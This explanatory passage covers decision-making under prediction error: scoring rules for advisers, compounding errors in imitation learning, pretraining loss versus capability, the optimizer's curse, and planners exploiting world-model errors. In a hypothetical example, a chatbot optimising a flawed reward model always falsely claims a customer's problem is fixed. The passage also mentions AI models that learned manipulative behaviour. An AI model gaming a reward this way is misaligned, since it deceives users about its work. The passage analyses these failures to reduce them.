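But all the company learns about wind is that the adviser thinks it is no better. The company must also be able to measure what it wants. Profit is easy to count, but Hudson notes that a decision maker's values are often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes those values or the decision maker's ability to report honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if a company has several advisers, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, at least when any adviser's information could change the decision. This rules out short-selling, the usual way for traders to profit from lowering a price that is too high. The company also can't pay advisers according to how much their information changed its mind. To give every adviser a strict reason to be honest, it must pay even those whose information turns out to be worthless.

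### Making advisers compete

Hudson proposes scoring two or more advisers against each other. Each adviser's pay is their own score minus the average score of the others. Moving the company towards a more predictable project would raise everyone's score, so it would not raise anyone's pay.

Suppose two advisers both know that solar has a 50% chance and wind 25%, but both say 20% for solar. The company builds the wind farm, and the advisers tie. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the company builds the solar plant instead, because it uses the more optimistic forecast for each project. The honest adviser then expects to win, with a log loss of 0.69 against the other's 0.92. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only their own forecasts, the company takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. In small experiments, training AI models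 to compete in this way made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had learned earlier.

The company no longer has to take bad actions at random, but the main proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. The advisers also have little reason to be precise about rejected projects. Both could give wind a 10% chance instead of 25% without losing anything. A large overestimate is riskier than a large underestimate, because the company might choose that project and expose the error.

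Competition can reveal who is better informed, but it may also cause bad decisions. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. The public sees the government's decisions, their results and the opposition's advice, but not what the advice would have led to. If both sides simply chose what they thought best, the public could not tell from these records whether following the opposition would have been better.

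Babichenko then supposes that each side cares only about passing the public's test. If both sides choose at the same time, a suitable scoring system can identify the better-informed side in the long run. If one side can react to the other's choice, no scoring system can do this in general. Even when identification is possible, the government has to choose actions that help it pass the test, which may not be the best for the public. With two possible actions, no scoring system that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the welfare the best decisions would achieve, and a government could guarantee half by tossing a coin.

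## Why do small prediction errors grow when a system acts for many steps?

The energy company makes one choice and waits for the result, but a driver makes hundreds of choices on a single trip, and each affects the situation the driver faces next. Developers often build systems for such tasks by imitation learning. They record an expert at work and train a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. This method is called behaviour cloning when the model then simply acts on its predictions.

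The expert's own choices determined which situations the records contain. Suppose an expert driver always stays within 20 cm of the centre of the lane. The model may predict the steering almost perfectly there, but a mistake could take the car a metre to one side, where the expert never went. Another mistake is then more likely, and it could take the car further out. The model's log loss on the expert's records doesn't measure how well it predicts in these positions.

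### One lost step or 368

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a model picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time in the situations the expert reaches. If the model can correct each error at the next step, it loses 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 step on average.

If the model cannot recover from its first error, it loses that step and all later ones. Step t goes well only if the model has made no error in the first t steps, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. The average number of lost steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ over all 1,000 steps, or about 368.

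| Steps in the task | Steps lost if each error can be corrected | Steps lost if the first error is final |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

The model can have the same accuracy and log loss on the expert's records in both columns. When the system cannot recover from an error, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of steps lost by about 90, because a longer task has more chances for error and more steps left to lose after each one. This growth slows only when most of the steps are already lost.

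Ross and Bagnell gave the standard bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of steps and ε the average error rate in the situations that the expert reaches. The chance that the model ever departs from the expert's path is at most Tε, the sum of the chances at each step. If it does depart, it can lose at most T steps. The average loss compared with the expert is therefore at most

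T × Tε = T²ε.

For 100 steps, the bound is 10, about twice the figure in the table. The loss can be that large if the errors come early. A model with a 10% chance of error on the first step and none after that has an average error rate of 0.1%, but an error on the first step loses all 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, so it doesn't rule out losing every step.

### Collecting corrections where the system goes

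One remedy is to train the model on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes a procedure in which the expert and the current model share control in each round, with the expert acting a certain fraction of the time. The expert labels every situation they reach with the action an expert would take there. The developers add these labeled situations to all the earlier data and train a new model on all of it.

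Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human supplied the correct steering, and in Super Mario Bros., a near-optimal planning program supplied the correct moves. DAgger did better than earlier approaches in both games.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Call u the most loss that a single error could add if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the model errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself during a task of T steps, its average loss on the task is at most uTε. The bound comes from considering what happens as control passes from the expert to the model one step at a time. Each handover changes the loss only when the model errs, and then it adds at most u.

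When the expert can correct any error at the next step, u is 1 and the bound for the 1,000-step task is one step. When the first error is final, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to T²ε. Corrections can therefore teach a car to steer back to the centre of its lane, but not to recover from a crash. The expert must also be available throughout training, as in the method Ortega and colleagues proposed for the prize-and-frog problem, and the half-trained model must be allowed to take some of the actions.

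### Log loss over a whole run

In the quadratic bound, the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth in error without corrections if developers train the model to minimise log loss and judge it on whole runs.

Low log loss can limit the damage from errors, even when the system can't recover from them. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and let L be the model's total log loss on one of the expert's runs. A model that draws its actions from its own probabilities would match every action in that run with probability e^(−L), which is at least 1 − L. So the chance that the model ever departs from what the expert would do is at most the average of L over the expert's runs. If that average is 0.02 nats, at least 98% of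 the model's runs are free of errors, whether they have 10 steps or 10,000.

This is consistent with the loss of 368 steps. A 0.1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps gives a total log loss of about 1 nat, which is too high for the argument to guarantee anything.

Foster and colleagues show how many demonstrations are enough to get the total down. Let n be the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies that the model could learn, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

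D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the model's runs differ from the expert's. For an expert who never varies, the chance that the model departs from the expert's actions during a run is at most D². With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, it is at most about 2%.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. Longer demonstrations contain more actions to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. In a 1,000-step task, a 2% chance of any error is equivalent to about one error every 50,000 steps.

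The number of possible policies must not grow with the length of the task, though. This is a reasonable assumption for a model that applies the same rule at every step, but less so for one that learns a separate rule for each step. The model must also be able to express the expert's policy using the information it has, which was not the case with the prize and the frog. If every additional step is worth another point, the possible loss still grows with the length of the task, but in proportion to T instead of T².

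When actions are continuous, a bound on the chance that a model departs from the expert is no help. A steering angle, for example, can take any value within a range, so the model will almost never match the expert's angle exactly and will depart at the first step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow much faster than quadratically. They considered smooth, deterministic experts in stable settings, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. Even there, the errors a smooth, deterministic imitator makes when it acts can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data.

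Small errors can grow even in a stable setting. As a simplified example, suppose a vehicle's surroundings halve any sideways deviation at each step, and the expert's records all come from the exact centre line. A model can copy the expert perfectly on the line and still react wrongly off it, for example by steering outwards by 60% of the deviation. Half of the old deviation remains and the model adds 60%, so the deviation grows by 10% a step. An initial error of 1 mm would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps. The records don't show the problem because the expert was never off the line.

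Simchowitz and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. The expert's runs can cover enough situations to show how to react to deviations, or the imitator can use a more complicated kind of policy. Such a policy might make abrupt changes, use information beyond the current situation, or vary how randomly it chooses depending on the situation. Their experiments support such policies, and they use the theory to explain the success of two popular robotics methods. Action chunking commits the robot to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

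### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Self-driving research can directly test how well prediction error indicates driving ability. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded inputs, and evaluators compare its choices with the human driver's. If the model turns towards a wall, its next input still comes from the human's position in the middle of the road. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions produce its next inputs, so the same turn would take the car into the wall.

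In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared open-loop tests, which measure prediction error on recorded drives, with tests in which the model drives. They found that prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and that two models with identical errors could drive dramatically differently. The correlation was much stronger when the recordings and error measure were chosen carefully, so the study is better evidence against careless open-loop tests than against open-loop tests in general.

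*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper conflict on nuPlan, a benchmark of real city driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's over the next several seconds. The closed-loop score rates simulated driving on factors such as collisions, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

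| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rules plus a neural network | 84 | 93 |
| PDM-Closed, rules only | 42 | 93 |
| IDM, a simple car-following rule | 38 | 76 |

PDM-Open, the planner with the best open-loop score, drove worst. It receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. These inputs are often enough to predict where a human will drive, because most driving is following the lane at a steady speed, but they are not enough to avoid a car that brakes.

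PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner can double its open-loop score without driving any better. It follows a rule-based planner's path for the first two seconds and uses a neural network to adjust the rest. In the simulator, it makes a new plan every fraction of a second, so the car never reaches the adjusted part. The adjustments raise the score by improving the forecast of the human driver's path, but they don't affect the driving.

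These closed-loop scores come from a simulation in which other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. That is a limitation, although the planners' scores were similar when the simulated traffic reacted to the car.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tries to make recorded data more informative about a system's own mistakes. It adds artificial camera views from positions, headings and speeds that the human driver never had. The method tests the planner on both recorded and artificial views, and gives the most weight to those closest to where the planner's own plan would have taken it. The score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best previous open-loop method. As in DAgger, the improvement came from examining the system in situations it might reach itself,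 but without an expert or a full simulation.

### Does lower pretraining loss mean a more capable language model?

A language model also builds on its own output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, only about 37% of answers will avoid one. Yet developers track progress with pretraining loss, which is a model's average log loss per token before they train it further for particular uses. This is in effect an open-loop test, because the model is predicting text that it did not write.

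OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on a held-out part of the company's code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could productively use step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, its tests on open problems in mathematics began to produce groundbreaking results.

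The research organisation METR measured how fast pretraining loss is falling in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing.

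This is good evidence that lower loss has gone with greater ability across generations of OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence that the lower loss produced the new abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost everything about the models was improving over the same years. OpenAI may also have changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting the losses, which would make loss per token hard to compare.

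Loss also doesn't reflect much of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and reasoning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply to OpenAI on behalf of its competitor Anthropic. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

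Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

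The 2026 acceleration also does not appear in two broad measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Coverage

Loss can also be a poor guide to which pretrained model will respond best to further training. Suppose each question has one correct answer, which the training data always give. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 5% on every question. Model B gives it a probability of nearly 100% on 90% of questions, but one in a million on the rest. A checker can recognise a correct answer, so each model may make several attempts.

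| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per answer (nats) | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| Questions solved with 1 attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Questions solved with 100 attempts | 99.4% | 90% |

Model B has the better log loss and does much better with one attempt, but model A does better with 45 or more attempts. Model A is also likely to gain more from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Model B almost never succeeds on the hardest tenth of the questions, so reinforcement learning has very little to strengthen there.

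Fan Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this difference with what they call the coverage profile. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the data distribution gives response y to prompt x, and π̂(y|x) the model's probability. For N attempts, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

with the prompts and responses drawn from the data. It is the share of cases in which the model makes the response at least N times too unlikely, so lower is better. With 100 attempts, it is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. The excess log loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can look good even when a few cases are hopeless.

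The team proved that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes N attempts and keeps the best. Low log loss guarantees good coverage too, but only weakly. If KL is the excess log loss on a whole response, then

Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e).

Small errors per token add up in this bound. An excess of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and reducing the coverage profile to 10% could then take more than e^100 attempts.

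Models do far better than that in practice. When the researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task with responses of different lengths, the excess log loss at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not change with length. They also proved that training a model to predict the next token can improve coverage faster than it improves log loss. This would help explain why pretraining is so useful even though log loss makes long tasks look harder than they are.

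Within a training run, excess log loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and improvements in log loss could be correlated with less success over many attempts. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the number of attempts was small, but coverage was the better predictor when it was large. A tournament designed to favour good coverage also picked better saved versions of a model than choosing the lowest excess log loss did.

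These results are consistent with OpenAI's record, because OpenAI compared successive generations of large models, whose losses differ widely, while Chen's team compared versions of small models on one artificial task. A developer can reasonably expect a large fall in loss to bring new abilities, yet decline to use loss to choose between two versions of the same model. Coverage is harder to use because nobody knows the true probabilities of the data, so developers have to estimate coverage indirectly. The theory also assumes that the model can represent the data distribution and that the data include good responses to the task.

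Making many attempts works only if failures do little harm and there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A program searching for a proof can discard 99 failures and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. A car gets one attempt at each bend unless it first tries out alternatives in a model of the road, in which case its choice is only as good as the model's predictions.

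## Why are predictions often too optimistic about the action a planner picks?

A planner uses a model to predict how each of many possible actions would turn out, then takes the one with the best prediction. That prediction tends to be too high, even when the model doesn't tend to overestimate any particular action.

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and a planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its gain by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two actions and about 3.24 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

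Picking the action with the highest estimate does no harm here, because every action is worth the same. But if the planner could take a sure payment worth 1 instead, it would refuse whenever the highest estimate exceeded 1. That happens 82% of the time, so the planner would lose an average of 0.82.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never lead to pleasant surprises on average. Let V be an action's estimate and μ its true value, and let c be the chosen action and b the one that is really best. The chosen action has the highest estimate, so V_c ≥ V_b, and it can't be worth more than the best, so μ_c ≤ μ_b. Therefore

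V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, because b doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average can't be negative.

The disappointment is smaller when one action is much better than the others. With three actions worth −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected a year later.) With values of −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates its choice by only 0.07 on average.

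Errors that the estimates share also matter less. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, it overestimates the value of every way of developing the field, so the error doesn't favor any option. If two equally good options always have the same error, the higher estimate is right on average.

A plan may also include later choices, and the estimate for the option picked at each one has the same bias. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the problem, considers a decision tree whose branches each end in a choice between two options. Taking the option with the higher estimate is still sensible, but using those estimates to value the whole tree makes the tree look better than it is. Averaging over more branches doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate used for each branch tends to be too high.

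### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with the decision maker's prior beliefs. The decision maker states a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, uses Bayes' rule to calculate each action's expected value given all the estimates (its posterior mean), and chooses the action with the highest posterior mean.

Suppose the ten actions' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors. The posterior mean is then half the estimate. The highest estimate averages 2.18, and the action it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average, which matches its average posterior mean. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because each posterior mean already reflects all the information used to make the choice.

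Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, but the correction can change it if some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, with the same prior, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 has a posterior mean of 1, while an estimate of 3 with an error of 3 has a posterior mean of 0.3.

The abstract calls this method "disciplined skepticism", but how well it works depends on the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions come from. If the decision maker uses the prior above when all ten actions are really worth 0, the highest posterior mean still averages 0.77, so the correction removes only half of the disappointment.

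### Calibrated for every action, but not for the chosen one

The estimates in the first example were unbiased but not calibrated, since an action with an estimate of 2 was still worth 0. Calibrating the forecasts for each action separately may not be enough either.

Suppose half of all days are snowy, and a commuter can take either the motorway or a back road. Both routes give an 80% chance of arriving on time on a clear day and a 20% chance on a snowy day. The motorway forecast uses the weather, so it is 80% on clear days and 20% on snowy days. The back-road forecast doesn't use the weather, so it is always 50%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

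A planner that picks the road with the higher forecast chance of arriving on time takes the motorway on clear days and the back road on snowy days. It expects to arrive on time on 65% of days but does so on only 50%. The back-road forecast is accurate on average over all days but too high on the snowy days, when the planner relies on it.

Suppose the planner can also take a train that arrives on time on 40% of days in any weather, and that its forecast is 40%. The planner never takes it, because one of the roads always has a higher forecast. Calibration on the chosen actions would fix this, because the back-road forecast would have to match the results on the days when the planner chooses the back road. This means lowering it to 20% on snowy days. The planner would then take the train in the snow and arrive on time on 60% of days overall.

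Checking only the chosen actions can't reveal an action that the planner wrongly rejects, as in the choice between a solar plant and a wind farm. Decision calibration therefore also checks the forecasts under other users' decision rules. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) applies this broader check to models that estimate a loss for every action.

### Searching a learned model

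A planner with a learned model of its surroundings may compare thousands of plans. Suppose the model greatly overrates one plan in 1,000 and is right about the rest. In a test on randomly chosen plans, it would be right 99.9% of the time. A planner that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of coming across an overrated one, but a planner that considers 10,000 is almost certain to come across one and choose it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model makes mistakes. It adds that an inaccurate model can also do well if the agent acts in ways that never expose the model's errors.

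Developers usually train such models to maximise the likelihood of the next observation, which is the same as minimising log loss, and then use them to maximise a reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models with a higher likelihood on an expert's data tended to get higher rewards. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data that represented the full range of situations and actions. In one cartpole test, the reward peaked and then fell while the loss on held-out data was still improving.

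They also altered a good cartpole model so that a controller using it performed badly, without lowering the model's likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the average reward over five trials from 176 to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. This shows that a model can have a serious fault that its likelihood doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such faults, because the researchers searched for this one deliberately. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

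### When more planning makes plans worse

If a planner exploits its model's errors, a longer search should sometimes produce a worse plan. Tian, Wen and Li tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) by carrying out the planner's best plan after every round of its search. The planner evaluated 300 sequences of actions in each round, then concentrated the next round on sequences like the 30 whose predicted final states were closest to the goal.

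On Wall, a task of moving through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. Success fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. For 122 of the problems, at least one round produced a plan that succeeded, but the plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of those.

The researchers tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always make plans this much worse. The model's predicted cost was almost no help in detecting these failures. On Wall, it separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUC of 0.51, where guessing would score 0.50.

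### Which errors change the choice?

An error that affects all plans equally may do less damage than a smaller one that favours a bad plan. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the two by starting a simulator from the same state many times and trying different plans. Let z_j be the actual outcome of plan j, p_j the predicted outcome, and z̄ and p̄ their averages over the plans. Then

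average of |p_j − z_j|² = |p̄ − z̄|² + average of |(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)|².

The first term is the error that all the plans share, and the second is the error in the predicted differences between them. The shared error can still affect which plan the planner picks, because shifting every predicted outcome can bring some closer to the goal than others.

The experiments covered four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans for each state. The shared error was the larger part of the total error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better in any of the 16 combinations, but it was on two tasks in a separate study with a fifth model. The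 corrections used the true outcomes, so they can be used to diagnose a model, but a working planner can't make them.

Min and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in models that predict a learned, compressed code for each image rather than the image itself. If a model gives every image nearly the same code, the next code becomes trivial to predict. Removing the part of the training that prevents this reduced the prediction error by a factor of more than 10,000, to about two millionths, but ruined the planning.

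| Task | Success, normal model | Success, model with tiny prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing an object into position) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 56% | 18% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Most of these rates come from a single set of 50 attempts, but the drop on PushT is far too large to be due to chance. Improving healthy models is harder. The researchers tried several training objectives over 72 runs. Some objectives improved the predicted differences between plans, but none of those tested with a planner was confirmed to raise success more than ordinary further training did.

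### Testing world models in a closed loop

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether world models that generate images or video help an agent act. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each, and the agent carries out the plan that looks best. It then observes the result and plans again. The main comparison used an agent controlled by a vision-language model, with and without a world model.

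| Task | Without a world model | Best result with one |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a photo | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Controlling a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The right-hand column shows the best of several models on each task, so the optimizer's curse also affects it. The gain on recognition, over 551 attempts, is too large to explain that way. The gain with the robot arm could easily be chance, since the best of seven models had four more successes in 200 attempts. But a weaker robot controller improved from 24.0% to 44.7%.

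Success depended more on whether the video showed the effects of the actions the agent was considering than on how attractive the video looked. Further training on actions and the resulting views raised one video model's success rate at finding places from 38.2% to 45.1%.

More simulation also helped here, unlike in Tian and colleagues' results. Increasing the average number of simulations per attempt from 3 to 11 raised one model's success at recognition from 53.4% to 61.0%. The results probably differ because the agent compared a few sensible proposals, whereas the planner on Wall searched 9,000 sequences and could move towards any that the model scored too highly.

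The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that whether a model ranks plans correctly and estimates their values accurately is more informative than whether it matches pixels. Another survey, *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), proposes that researchers report the gap between a model's open-loop quality and its closed-loop success. Closed-loop tests detect both overrated plans and errors that grow over many steps, but a low success rate doesn't show which of the two caused the failures.

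### Learned rewards

Even a perfect model of the world can lead to bad plans if the planner has the wrong measure of success. When developers can't write down what they want as a formula, they often train a reward model on examples people have rated, then optimise a system to score well on it.

Suppose a support chatbot's reward model is exactly right about every reply except one, which falsely claims that the problem is fixed. This reply makes up 0.1% of the rated examples. It is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The best reply is worth 0.9. The average error on the rated examples is only 0.001, but a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply would always make the false claim, for a regret of 0.9.

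Low error does guarantee low regret if every reply is common enough in the data. Let e be the average size of the error and s the smallest share of the data that any reply has. The chosen reply scores at least as high as the best one, so the regret is at most the sum of the errors on those two replies. Each makes up at least a share s of the data, so s times that sum is at most e. Therefore

regret ≤ e/s.

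With e and s both 0.001, the bound is 1, which allows the failure above. If every reply made up at least 10% of the data, the same average error would limit the regret to 0.01. But a language model can produce so many replies that most never appear in the data, which makes the bound useless.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related result for systems whose training penalises them for moving away from an original model. Regret depends on how accurate the reward model is on the labelled data and on how well those data cover the outputs that training may lead to, from those favoured by the learned reward to those favoured by the true one. More labels of the same kind improve accuracy but may not improve coverage, so the paper proposes using this range to choose which outputs to label.

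### Staying close to the data

If nobody can collect the missing data, developers can limit how far a system moves away from the data they have. Suppose the chatbot may give each reply at most five times as often as it appears in the rated examples. The reward model's average error on the chatbot's replies is then at most 5e, or 0.005, and the false claim makes up at most 0.5% of replies. But the limit applies equally to good replies, so an excellent reply that makes up 0.1% of the examples can make up at most 0.5% of the chatbot's replies.

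A pessimistic policy instead lowers each estimate to allow for its uncertainty before choosing an action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares this with a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimate. The pessimistic policy's guarantee requires good data only on the best action, while the greedy policy's requires good data on every action that any candidate reward function would rank highest. But a pessimistic policy is harder to implement and may reject an excellent action because few people have tried it.

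Simple limits on the actions can also fail to prevent overly optimistic predictions. Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range in the model's training data.

| Task | Success | Success with the limit | Solved problems lost | Solved problems lost with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 64% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 70% | 7% | 1% |

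The limit helped on Wall but lowered success on the other two tasks. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before the limit was applied. The planner was mostly combining ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

Their better remedy checks each plan against its own predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions that should lead from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. On Wall, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks tested. The check can't detect a wrong prediction that is consistent with the plan's actions.

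### Models that predict only what planning needs

Another approach is to change what the model learns. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what affects the value of plans. Let v(s) be the value of being in situation s. For a policy π, the Bellman update estimates the value of the current situation from the immediate reward r and the next situation s′:

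(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where γ is a discount on later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same updates for all of them. It can ignore the pattern of the clouds if the clouds don't affect the reward. Grimm's paper credits the same principle for the success of several earlier systems, including the game-playing program MuZero.

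A value-equivalent model can have a very high log loss. Suppose a detour takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, and a model predicts that it always takes 30. The model gives zero probability to both times that occur, so its log loss is infinite. Its prediction is still exactly right for a driver who wants to minimise average travel time. But a driver whose train leaves in 35 minutes would trust the prediction, take the detour and miss the train half the time. A value-equivalent model therefore lacks the main advantage of a general forecast, which is that people with different goals can use it.

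Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy together. Each update raises a lower bound on the policy's expected reward in the real environment, so the model and the policy share one objective. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier methods overall, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. Because the model is fitted to the policy it was trained with, it is less useful for comparing very different policies.

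Even a model trained for planning learns from limited data, so its highest estimate is still likely to be too high. Estimating the chosen action's value again, with data that wasn't used to choose it, avoids that bias. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second estimate would average 0.

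## How can the effects of a policy be measured directly?

Re-estimating the value of a chosen action requires new data, and the possible sources of that data depend on what the action changes. The table gives suitable measures for the umbrella, the rain dance and the forecast that people read.

| Situation | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes only the payoff | Carrying an umbrella | Cost of following the forecasts, added up over past records; log loss or the Brier score if the users are unknown |
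| The action changes the outcome | Prescribing a drug | Randomised trial of the policy; off-policy evaluation if a trial is impossible and the records are good enough |
| The forecast changes the outcome | Publishing a bank's chance of failure | Outcomes with and without the forecast, with access to it assigned at random |

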